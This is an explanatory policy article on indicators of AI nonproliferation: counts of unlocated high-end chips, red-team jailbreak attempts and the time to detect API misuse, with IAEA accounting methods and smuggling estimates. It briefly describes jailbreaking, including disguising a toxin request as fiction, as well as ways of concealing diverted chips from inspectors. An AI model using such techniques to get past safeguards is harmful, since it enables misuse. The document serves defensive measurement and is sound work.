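# Measuring AI nonproliferation: untracked chips, jailbreak attempts and the time to detect API misuse

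## What are these indicators, and what are they meant to show?

AI nonproliferation means trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, criminals and hostile states. The name comes from nuclear policy, where governments try to stop the spread of weapons and the material used to make them. Governments try to track the advanced chips that train and run the strongest AI models, while the companies that own those models try to control how customers use them. Three indicators could help show whether this works: the number of high-end AI chips whose location is unknown, the number of attempts a tester needs to break a model's safeguards, and the time a company takes to notice misuse of its model.

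The number of untracked chips and the time to detect misuse should fall, while the number of attempts needed to jailbreak a model should rise. Suppose a government office published all three indicators every year, with these invented figures. This year the office cannot account for 60,000 high-end chips, down from 80,000 last year. A tester needed 400 attempts to break a leading model's safeguards, up from 150. A company raised the alarm eleven hours after a hired attacker sent the first harmful request, down from three days. All three changes would be good news, provided that the office counted and tested in the same way both years.

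### The terms behind the figures

A high-end AI chip is a data-centre processor powerful enough to train or run leading AI models. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, though its successors also qualify as high-end. Because these chips differ considerably in power, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A chip with twice the power of an H100 counts as two. The conversion matters for the imaginary bulletin because 60,000 missing older chips would give whoever holds them far less computing power than 60,000 of the newest.

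Many of these chips fall under export controls, the laws that limit which goods a company may sell abroad, to whom and for what use. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. The indicator is broader than diversion and covers any manufactured chip that nobody has shown to be destroyed and whose present location no responsible body can confirm. Some of those chips will have been smuggled, but others may be in ordinary data centres whose owners nobody has asked about them.

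Jailbreak attempts and detection time concern the models themselves. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Because the customer never holds the model, the company can use safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, watching accounts over time and checking who its customers are. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help those safeguards should block, for example by disguising a request for a toxin recipe as a scene in a novel.

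A red team is a group of people with permission to play the attacker in order to test a defence. Its members can make the jailbreak attempts that are counted, and they carry out the misuse in the detection test. That test measures the time from the first act of misuse to the company's first correct alarm. The time until the company cuts off the account is a separate figure, called the time to containment, and is usually longer.

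### Where the indicators come from

All three indicators appear in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper that sets out a plan for national security in an age of very capable AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the plan under deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence deals with rival states, where a government that bid for AI dominance would risk sabotage from the others. Competitiveness includes domestic chip factories and military use of AI. Nonproliferation is aimed at people whom deterrence does not reach, chiefly terrorist groups and other non-state actors who might use advanced AI to engineer a bioweapon or carry out cyberattacks.

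Their nonproliferation plan has three parts:

- Compute security means knowing where high-end chips are and keeping them from unauthorised holders. Governments would track the chips, monitor shipments and stop smuggling.
- Information security means guarding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that amount to the model itself, as a state guards classified intelligence.
- AI security means technical measures by developers to detect and prevent malicious use. The model here is the DNA synthesis industry, where companies screen orders so as not to supply the makings of a biological weapon.

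RAND, an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The argument for compute security compares AI processors to enriched uranium, since expertise alone isn't enough to build either a bomb or an AI system. Both are physical goods that few producers can make, so knowing where they are helps a government judge who could build what. The nuclear record gives this some support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failure of the strongest widely used system for checking nonproliferation, which the International Atomic Energy Agency operates under its fullest agreements with states. It reports the same for the strongest systems used to verify bilateral arms treaties and test bans. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations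 and detected all of them, whereas weaker predecessors missed some major ones.

A few cases are weak evidence, and the list omits any violation that nobody caught. Still, the gap between the strong systems and their predecessors is a good reason to ask how well a control works, not only whether one exists.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the amount of hardware needed for a given dangerous capability shrinks as chips and algorithms improve. A steady total of 60,000 missing chips would therefore be a growing problem. People can also use a chip from another continent, so even a complete register of locations would show who houses each chip but might not show who rents it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*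 (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking single shipments to managing how much computing power a buyer accumulates and uses over time.

The nonproliferation plan is mainly about terrorists and other non-state groups, but the current debate over missing chips is about China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes smuggling on a scale likely to significantly undermine American controls on China. A count of missing chips would combine a company's tens of thousands of diverted chips with a criminal group's fifty, and the fifty would barely change the total. Using the count to assess the terrorism risk would require knowing who holds the chips and how many each holder has, which is harder to establish than the total.

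### A short list of metrics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a short list of measures, in an appendix, to show whether chip tracking and misuse prevention are improving. For compute security, they propose the "number of high-end AI chips with location unknown". Under jailbreaks, they list the "number of attempts before jailbreak" and the "time to detect a red team member abusing API". Beside the detection time, they write KYC, short for "know your customer", the practice of verifying who clients are and whether they have a legitimate need.

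The nonproliferation part of the list has two more entries. One is a trial of whether amateurs in a closed test setting can create powerful biological or cyber weapons, which measures how dangerous the capability is. It belongs beside the other figures because a jailbreak matters more when the model could really help, but it does not measure how well the controls are working. The other entry covers "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for fully automated AI research in which systems become more and more capable. Its measures are the fraction of computing power spent on upgrading safeguards and the tolerance for a risk of omnicide, the killing of all humanity. Both concern how cautiously a developer proceeds, and neither shows whether a terrorist or criminal could obtain the capability.

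The list describes each metric in only a phrase and sets no targets. It doesn't specify who should do the counting, which chips qualify as high-end, what requests the testers should try, or which red-team action marks the start of the abuse. These choices can change a measurement by a large factor, so two organizations could both follow the list and publish figures that aren't comparable.

Information security is one of the three parts of the plan, but none of the indicators measures it. All three indicators could improve in a year when someone stole the weights of the best model. The thief could then run the model without the company's filters or account checks, and the count of jailbreak attempts on the official API would not include that use.

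The same appendix describes four defences for a model behind an API: customer checks, filters on requests and answers, continuous monitoring of user behaviour, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. The count of jailbreak attempts would mostly test the filters, the circuit breakers and the model's own refusals, because a single request either gets past them or does not. Detection time would test the monitoring and the customer checks, which may catch someone whose requests each look harmless alone, or someone who has already found a working jailbreak. Because the two indicators test different defences, a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

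Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present nonproliferation as a way to give policymakers time to make society more resilient and put longer-lasting defences in place, not as a permanent defence. A control that delays a hostile group by two years therefore succeeds if policymakers use that time to prepare. On this view, the trend in an indicator matters more than whether it ever reaches a perfect score.

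One informal proposal for APIs, from an online discussion of AI safety, is to collect the average time a company takes to close an account engaged in misuse, the logs of the five most severe cases, and an estimate of how many users a month have meaningful exchanges with a jailbroken model. It sets a rough threshold of one day for closing accounts, on the reasoning that a longer average leaves little chance of keeping state actors from using API models for a lot of misuse, at least the kinds that don't require major scale. Large-scale misuse would more likely move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. People seeking dangerous chemical or biological knowledge would do better with an API.

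These figures would have the advantage of describing real misuse. However, an average closing time covers only the accounts that the company closed, so it leaves out the misusers the company never noticed, who matter most. A red team avoids this problem because it knows when its own misuse began and can report that the company never detected it. The one-day mark also refers to containment rather than detection, so a company could detect misuse within an hour and still fail to contain it within a day.

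### Effort and outcome

Counting what governments and companies have done about a risk is much easier than finding out what difference it made. The numbers of rules passed, licences refused, filters installed and reviewers hired are all measures of effort. Outcome measures record results, such as where the chips ended up or whether an attacker got the answer they wanted.

The number of safeguards in place can be a poor guide to how well they work. The United States already had sweeping controls on chip sales to China in 2024, when CNAS reported that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials could reliably tell who had AI chips after export. The government therefore applied its controls regardless of the end user. Nobody could have counted the unlocated chips that year, even though a count of the rules would have looked impressive. On the model side, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026)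 write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that leading developers deploy significant safeguards, but researchers consistently find ways round them.

Looser export rules also need to be judged by their effects, which the number of licences granted does not measure. Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200, a successor to the H100, to China was ostensibly meant to keep Chinese buyers on American designs in the long term. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that the policy does not appear to be changing China's push to build its own AI hardware and software, and that in the short term the chips help Chinese firms make up for a shortage of computing power.

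Outcome figures for safety are also hard for outsiders to get. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, public rankings of model performance change within hours of a release, but developers test safety privately, against their own standards and with no obligation to publish. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed American agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified benchmarking process. These measures may inform officials, but they will not let anyone else check a company's claims.

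The three indicators measure outcomes only partly. The ultimate goal is to prevent attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that were prevented, and catastrophic attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence for any particular control. The indicators therefore measure an earlier step, which is whether a hostile group could get the chips or obtain harmful answers from a model. The chip figure is meant to estimate how many chips are actually untracked. Jailbreak attempts and detection times come from drills, so they show how the defence copes with hired attackers rather than real ones.

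Each of these indicators is a proxy for what policymakers want. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper on the law of emerging technologies, explains that legal rules often rely on proxy terms and metrics to serve an underlying purpose, and that a common way for such rules to fail is for the proxy not to match the purpose. For example, a company could tune its filters to the tricks its usual testers favour, which would raise the number of attempts needed to jailbreak its model without giving much more protection against anyone else. A government could raise the threshold for a "high-end" chip, and thousands of missing processors would no longer be counted even though none had been found.

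## How could chips of unknown location be counted?

Nuclear inspectors have checked for missing material since the early 1960s, and much of their method carries over to chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It divides nuclear sites into accounting areas, and the operator of each area records what enters and leaves and periodically takes stock of what is there. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) calls the gap between the records and the stock material unaccounted for, or MUF, and calculates it as follows:

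MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships out 30 kg and then measures 108 kg, its book inventory is 110 kg and its MUF is 2 kg.

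Those 2 kg may not be missing. Plants that handle powders and liquids can't measure them exactly, so the IAEA expects some MUF there and calculates how much measurement error could explain. A thief can exploit this by removing a little material without changing the records, hoping the loss will look like measurement error. Where the material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. Any other figure means something has gone wrong, though it may only be a clerical mistake.

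The IAEA also has to decide how large a loss it must be able to detect. It uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

The time inspectors have to notice a loss of nuclear material depends on how long a state would need to turn it into bomb components. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary set detection goals that roughly follow these times: one month for fresh material that could go straight into a weapon, three months for such material in used fuel, and one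 year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. The one-month goal is longer than the time needed to convert plutonium metal. The agency has since moved towards inspection plans tailored to each state.

No inspection is certain to find a loss, so the agency also sets a target probability of detecting one. It uses 20%, 50% and 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. Repeated inspections raise the overall chance of detection. Five independent inspections at 20% each would catch a persistent loss about two times in three. The agency relies partly on the fear of early discovery to deter states from trying.

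### The formula applied to chips

Suppose a company takes delivery of 10,000 H100s at a new data centre. A year later, inspectors visit and verify 9,400 of them. The company has documents showing that it scrapped 300 and that another 200 are on their way to a second site. The beginning inventory is zero, the additions are 10,000, the removals are 500 and the ending inventory is 9,400:

(0 + 10,000 − 500) − 9,400 = 100

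The company has 100 unlocated chips. The 200 in transit have left this site's account but not the country's, so somebody has to check that they arrive. The IAEA does this for nuclear material by matching each recorded shipment with a recorded receipt. If the 200 chips never reach the second site, the national total of unlocated chips is 300.

A dishonest company could sell 100 chips and claim to have scrapped 400, which would bring the gap to zero. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes overstating removals in this way, understating deliveries, borrowing items from another site for the day of the inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. All of these methods would work with chips, so the figure of 100 is reliable only if the scrap and delivery records are accurate and inspectors can tell a working chip from an empty casing.

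### What counts as unlocated?

The calculation above assumed that inspectors verified every chip still on the site. In practice they would probably visit some data centres and take the owners' word for others. Here is a less tidy version of the same stock, leaving out the 300 scrapped chips:

| What the authorities know | Chips |
|---|---|
| Inspectors verified them in the past 90 days | 4,000 |
| Inspectors verified them longer ago | 2,000 |
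| The owner declared them, but nobody has checked | 3,400 |
| Documents show them in transit | 200 |
| Investigators traced them to a buyer barred from having them | 40 |
| Nobody knows where they are | 60 |

The narrowest total is 60. Adding the 40 diverted chips gives 100, the number that have escaped control. A sceptic could also add the 3,400 declared chips, for a total of 3,500, because an owner's declaration is only a claim until somebody checks it. Requiring a check within the past 90 days would add 2,000 more, and including the chips in transit would bring the total to 5,700. The largest total is 95 times the smallest only because it uses a broader definition of "unknown location".

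An official report should publish the groups separately, because each needs a different response. An inspector can determine the status of the 3,400 declared chips by visiting, but finding the 60 chips with unknown locations takes an investigation. The diverted chips also need their own line, because otherwise tracing them could look like recovering them. When investigators traced the 40 chips to a barred buyer, the number with unknown locations fell from 100 to 60, but the buyer still had the chips.

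The result also depends on whether the unit is chips or computing power. Suppose the 60 untraced chips are old models with a third of an H100's speed, and the 40 diverted ones are new models two and a half times as fast as an H100. The old chips then amount to 20 H100-equivalents and the new ones to 100. An agency that recovered all the old chips would cut the number of chips outside control by 60%, but their total computing power by only 17%. Publishing both units would show this difference.

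H100-equivalents have their own weakness, because speed isn't the only thing that matters in a chip. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (November 2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft limits memory as well as speed, to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run across many small groups of chips.

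### Registries and records of resale

To calculate how many chips should be present, an authority needs a record of each chip from manufacture to destruction. Under the draft treaty, monitoring would start at the factories that make the processors and their memory, and continue through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Each country would have to register every group of chips above a set size within 120 days of the treaty's start, giving the group's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and the equipment that connects them. The country would then update the register at least every 90 days.

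Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction, and owners could not salvage parts from them without permission. This would make it much harder for a company to hide the sale of 100 chips by claiming to have scrapped them.

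Registering new chips at the factory is fairly simple because so few companies make them, but chips already in use are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues would reconstruct their history from several years of sales records held by chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and by server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Officials would then compare these sales with what owners declare. A firm that bought 4,000 chips according to the records but declared 3,500 would have to explain the other 500.

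Sales records do not show who holds a chip after its first buyer resells it. A licence can extend the record by requiring the buyer to report each resale or move, and each later buyer to accept the same duty. The draft treaty would ban any sale or transfer that its technical body has not authorised and tracked, though sales within and between member countries would normally be approved. A reporting duty works best on owners who mean to comply. A smuggler who buys chips through a shell company will not report the resale, but the missing report gives inspectors a reason to visit.

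Even this strict draft would not register every chip. Formal registration of all chips and sales was considered but left out, because few loose chips were expected to remain once countries had catalogued the larger groups. That expectation could easily be wrong if resellers broke up large orders, and records that cover only groups above a certain size would not show it.

### Counting on site

If a chip's location can't be verified remotely, an inspector has to visit the site, compare the serial numbers in the racks with the register, and test some of the chips to make sure they are real. The result is certain to hold only on the day of the visit, because the chips could be moved the next morning.

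Seals and cameras can keep a count valid for longer. If a reactor core has stayed under seal since the last inspection, the IAEA does not recount the fuel until the operator next opens the core. Seals on server racks and cameras at the loading doors could serve the same purpose in a data centre. Scher and colleagues include tamper-proof cameras in the equipment they want installed. However, technicians have to open racks to replace faulty parts, so each repair would break a seal and require a new check.

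Inspectors also don't need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, a check on one chip chosen at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that *n* such checks all find nothing is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 299 checks. So 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

That calculation treats the stock as very large. For a limited stock, the IAEA uses this formula and rounds the answer up:

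n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, D is the number missing, and β is the risk the inspectors accept of overlooking the gap. With 10,000 chips, 100 missing and a β of 5%, the inspectors need to check 296 chips. The next table gives the number of checks for other numbers of missing chips in a stock of 10,000, using the IAEA's three detection levels and 95%.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | 20% chance of detection | 50% | 90% | 95% |
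|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 139 | 424 | 1,341 | 1,708 |
| 100 | 23 | 70 | 228 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Small gaps take many more checks to find than large ones. The size of the stock also matters more than the figure of 299 suggests. About 300 checks would be enough to find a 1% gap among a million chips, but that gap would be 10,000 chips. Finding a gap of 100 chips in the same stock, again with 95% confidence, would take about 29,500 checks. An inspectorate therefore has to decide how many missing chips would matter before it can decide how many chips to check.

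These sums rest on several assumptions:

- The inspectors choose the chips at random, and the owner does not learn the choice early enough to prepare.
- Each check is independent. Suppose inspectors save time by checking 38 complete servers with eight chips each, or 304 chips in all. If the missing chips disappeared as complete servers, this amounts to only 38 checks, and the chance of finding a 1% gap drops from 95% to about 32%.
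- A check always recognises a missing chip. If dummies fool the inspectors one time in five, 299 checks give a 91% chance of detection.
- Chips stay where they are during the inspection. Otherwise an owner with two data centres could show the same chips twice.
- The list is complete.

Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If they misread one serial number in a thousand, 299 checks have about a 26% chance of making at least one chip seem missing when it isn't. Rechecking would correct most of these errors, but only if the inspectors have time to do it before they report.

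Detecting that chips are missing is also easier than measuring how many, and the indicator needs the number. Suppose inspectors check 300 of the 10,000 chips and find three missing. Their best estimate is that 100 are missing overall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 to 290. If next year's estimate were 150, nobody could tell whether the problem had grown. A published total based on sampling should include its margin of error, and a government that wants to follow the trend will need far more checks than one that only wants to know whether chips are missing.

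### Chips that never reached the list

Random checks can't find a chip that nobody registered, and nuclear inspection had its worst failures with a similar problem, finding sites that nobody declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the older IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Other governments discovered the secret programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. But Iraq came close despite regular inspections, which shocked policymakers into strengthening the system.

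Since the 1990s the IAEA has therefore tried to verify that a state's declaration is complete (it leaves no sites out) as well as correct (it gives the right amounts for the sites it lists). For chips, the accounting formula and the random checks mainly test correctness. Comparing declarations with factory and sales records partly tests completeness, because it can reveal missing chips that left the factory but appear in nobody's declaration. Estimates of smuggled chips have to draw on other evidence as well.

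Undeclared chips are harder to find in smaller groups. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which have large buildings, electrical substations and a visible heat signature. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 16 use roughly 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building. To find groups this small, Scher and colleagues propose making undercover purchases, monitoring black markets and paying owners who hand over their chips for storage.

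### How many missing chips matter?

Physics determines the IAEA's significant quantity, but nothing similar determines how many chips are dangerous. The nearest equivalent is the number of chips needed to complete, in a reasonable time, a training run that a government wants to prevent.

Scher and colleagues measure training in FLOP (floating-point operations), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Their proposed treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would require approval for runs above 10^22. The time a run takes is its total operations divided by the number the chips complete each second. Assuming each H100 chip works at half its top speed with low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

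This is one of their reasons for letting people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Another is that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would own that many. They chose this limit partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, and they accept that it might have to fall to eight.

The same calculation gives a deadline for finding larger groups. The table below compares the time each group would need to complete the banned run with the time the draft gives authorities to register such groups after the treaty takes effect.

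| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two columns match closely, much as the IAEA's detection goals follow the time needed to make bomb parts. They also show why the later updates, one every 90 days, would not be enough on their own. If 1,000 chips disappeared the day after an update, their new holder could finish the banned run more than two months before the next update was due. Large groups of chips would need continuous monitoring by cameras or resident inspectors, while an occasional visit might be enough for small groups.

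Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative set the level of concern far higher in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), at thousands of chips rather than 16. Such a threshold makes sense for larger training runs. At the speeds assumed above, 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but 10,000 could finish it in about four months. Someone worried about a rival state training a leading model can therefore ignore a few dozen missing chips. Scher and colleagues can't, because they want to prevent a development that they believe could kill everyone, and they don't know how much computing power it would take.

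The 100 unlocated chips in the earlier example are about six times the draft treaty's allowance and a small fraction of the number that concerns the Oxford researchers. The allowance applies to each group of chips, so 100 chips spread over 20 owners would break no rule. If someone gathered them in one place, they could complete the banned run in four months. The IAEA worries about a similar problem it calls protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts of nuclear material until they add up to a significant quantity. A buyer could likewise collect chips in batches of ten without any single loss looking serious.

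Thresholds based on training may also be too high to guard against terrorism, because a group that obtains a finished model does not have to train one. Even 16 missing H100s could matter for this threat. The draft treaty lists their combined memory as 1,280 gigabytes, which is enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, with some room left for running it.

Any threshold would need regular revision as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and conclude that the smallest group of chips worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate. A threshold of 1,000 chips would have to drop to about 330 after one year, 110 after two and 37 after three. They propose banning much AI research partly because ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous,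 and no inspectorate could count them.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than most nuclear material. They are separate items, so the count should balance exactly and nobody can blame a gap on measurement error. They can also carry serial numbers, which plutonium powder can't, so a register can show which chips are missing as well as how many. If police later seize a missing chip, the register will also show who last declared it. But inspectors can test nuclear material for radiation, while a chip in a warehouse gives off nothing. The heat and power use that reveal a data centre appear only when it is switched on.

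Chips also lose their commercial value much sooner than plutonium loses its usefulness in a bomb, because faster chips replace them. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as they are today. Some of its isotopes decay slowly, and the IAEA corrects its accounts for this. Plutonium-241, for example, takes about 14 years to lose half its atoms. A five-year-old chip, however, will be of little help to a company racing the best-equipped developers, so counting every unlocated chip ever made would overstate what a rival state could do with them.

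Old chips still matter, though, because better training methods may make them more useful to a group that wants one particular dangerous capability, even as they become less suited to training the newest models. Reporting missing chips by year of manufacture would let readers use the figures to assess both the threat from such a group and the threat from someone training a model that rivals the newest ones.

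The largest difference is that a thief has to take plutonium away to use it, whereas people can use a chip remotely. The IAEA makes a related distinction between diverting material and misusing a declared site, for example by secretly producing plutonium in a reactor that inspectors already visit. A chip count would not reveal a forbidden training run in a registered data centre, just as MUF would not reveal plutonium that was never recorded. The draft treaty therefore requires inspectors to monitor how registered chips are used as well as where they are.

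## How many chips have been smuggled?

The closest published figures to a count of unlocated chips are two estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken to China. In the newer one, *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

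### From known cases to an estimate

Epoch began with twelve cases from indictments and press investigations. The smallest involves a college student and six A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The largest is an alleged scheme at the American server maker Supermicro, which Epoch puts at about 80,000 chips. The second largest involves 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of that computing power.

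The true total could be lower than 282,000, because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be higher, because the list leaves out smugglers who weren't caught. Epoch adjusts for both problems.

It first lowers the two big entries by assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall, with a range of 61% to 94%. Finally, it adjusts for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that investigators and journalists have found 25% of smuggled chips.

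A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. The Supermicro entry falls from 141,000 to about 106,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed entry from 111,000 to about 55,000. The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000:

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's median for this method is 530,000. It differs from the rough estimate because Epoch ran many simulations, each with values drawn at random from the full ranges. The rough estimate is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter most. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

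| Input | Values tried | Resulting H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 10% to 80% | 1,530,000 to 190,000 |
| Missing Megaspeed chips that went to China | none to all | 430,000 to 790,000 |
| Accuracy of reports | 61% to 94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |
| Supermicro servers that went to China | half to all | 500,000 to 720,000 |

Varying the detection rate changes the estimate eightfold, while none of the other inputs doubles it. The detection rate also has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch looked at detection rates for other crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That reasoning is sensible, but it isn't precise enough to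 distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 50%, which would halve the estimate. Epoch also isn't fully consistent about the range, giving 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in one of its notes.

Using a single detection rate also assumes that large and small schemes are equally likely to be caught. If investigators find large schemes more easily, the undetected schemes are mostly small, and multiplying the Supermicro case by four overestimates the total. If the biggest smugglers are the best at hiding, it underestimates the total.

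### Counting from the Chinese end

Smuggled chips also have to reach a buyer, so Epoch made a second estimate from the market inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, and dealers advertise them openly enough for journalists to find them. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell, generally between 204 and 12,000 a year.

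Epoch raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months, and that a single seller handled almost $400 million of them. Epoch then added an allowance for buyers who arrange smuggling without a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

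The headline figure of 660,000 is a weighted average of the two methods, with more weight on the known cases. Its published range is probably too narrow. The range starts at 290,000, which is higher than the bottom of either method's own range (180,000 and 230,000), because the simulation averages a separate draw from each method. A low draw from one is usually offset by a higher draw from the other. But both methods could be too high for the same reason, such as press reports that exaggerate the trade. If their errors always moved together, the bottom of the combined range would fall between 180,000 and 230,000, and the top would rise above 1.6 million.

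### The earlier estimate

In June 2025, CNAS published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In 2023 they had given a 50% chance that a concerted effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their central figure rose about elevenfold.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, many small dealers buy chips through shell companies and sell them into China. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 such dealers and verified 25 of them, so Grunewald and Fist assumed a range of 38 to 150, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and pass on 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the dealer route was in use on a large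 scale, a 20% chance that both were, and about a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong.

The dealer-based estimate depends heavily on sales per dealer. Press reports suggested an average of only about 200 chips a year, and 70 dealers selling 200 each would move 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. Grunewald and Fist used that average as the bottom of their range because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Most of the estimate therefore comes from assuming that large orders are fairly common. That may be true, but reporters are also more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, as CNAS acknowledges.

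Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips on cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would not appear on a public website, so CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

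The cases made public since then look more like the second route, which CNAS thought less likely in 2024. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases each involve a single company in Southeast Asia buying tens of thousands of chips. If the allegations are true, this route accounts for most of the known smuggling through 2025.

### Why the two estimates can't be subtracted

CNAS's figure of 140,000 is a number of chips, while Epoch's headline figure of 660,000 is in H100-equivalents. The difference of 520,000 therefore combines extra smuggling with better hardware, and is not the number of chips smuggled in 2025.

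Epoch compares the two estimates for 2024 more fairly by putting them in the same units. It gives CNAS's median as 136,000 chips, or 103,000 H100-equivalents, and its own as 169,000 chips, or 159,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch assumed that more of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and fewer were A100s. For 2025 alone, Epoch's median is 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents.

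Even those figures don't add up exactly. Epoch's medians for the two years sum to 639,000 H100-equivalents, while its median for the whole period is 663,000 before rounding. They differ because the median of a sum usually isn't equal to the sum of the medians when a distribution has a long tail of very high values. Subtracting one median from another would therefore give a slightly wrong answer even within a single model.

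The two estimates for 2024 are reasonably close, but their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would, because Epoch based its dealer calculation on CNAS's and reused several of its ranges. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk, also started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

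### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

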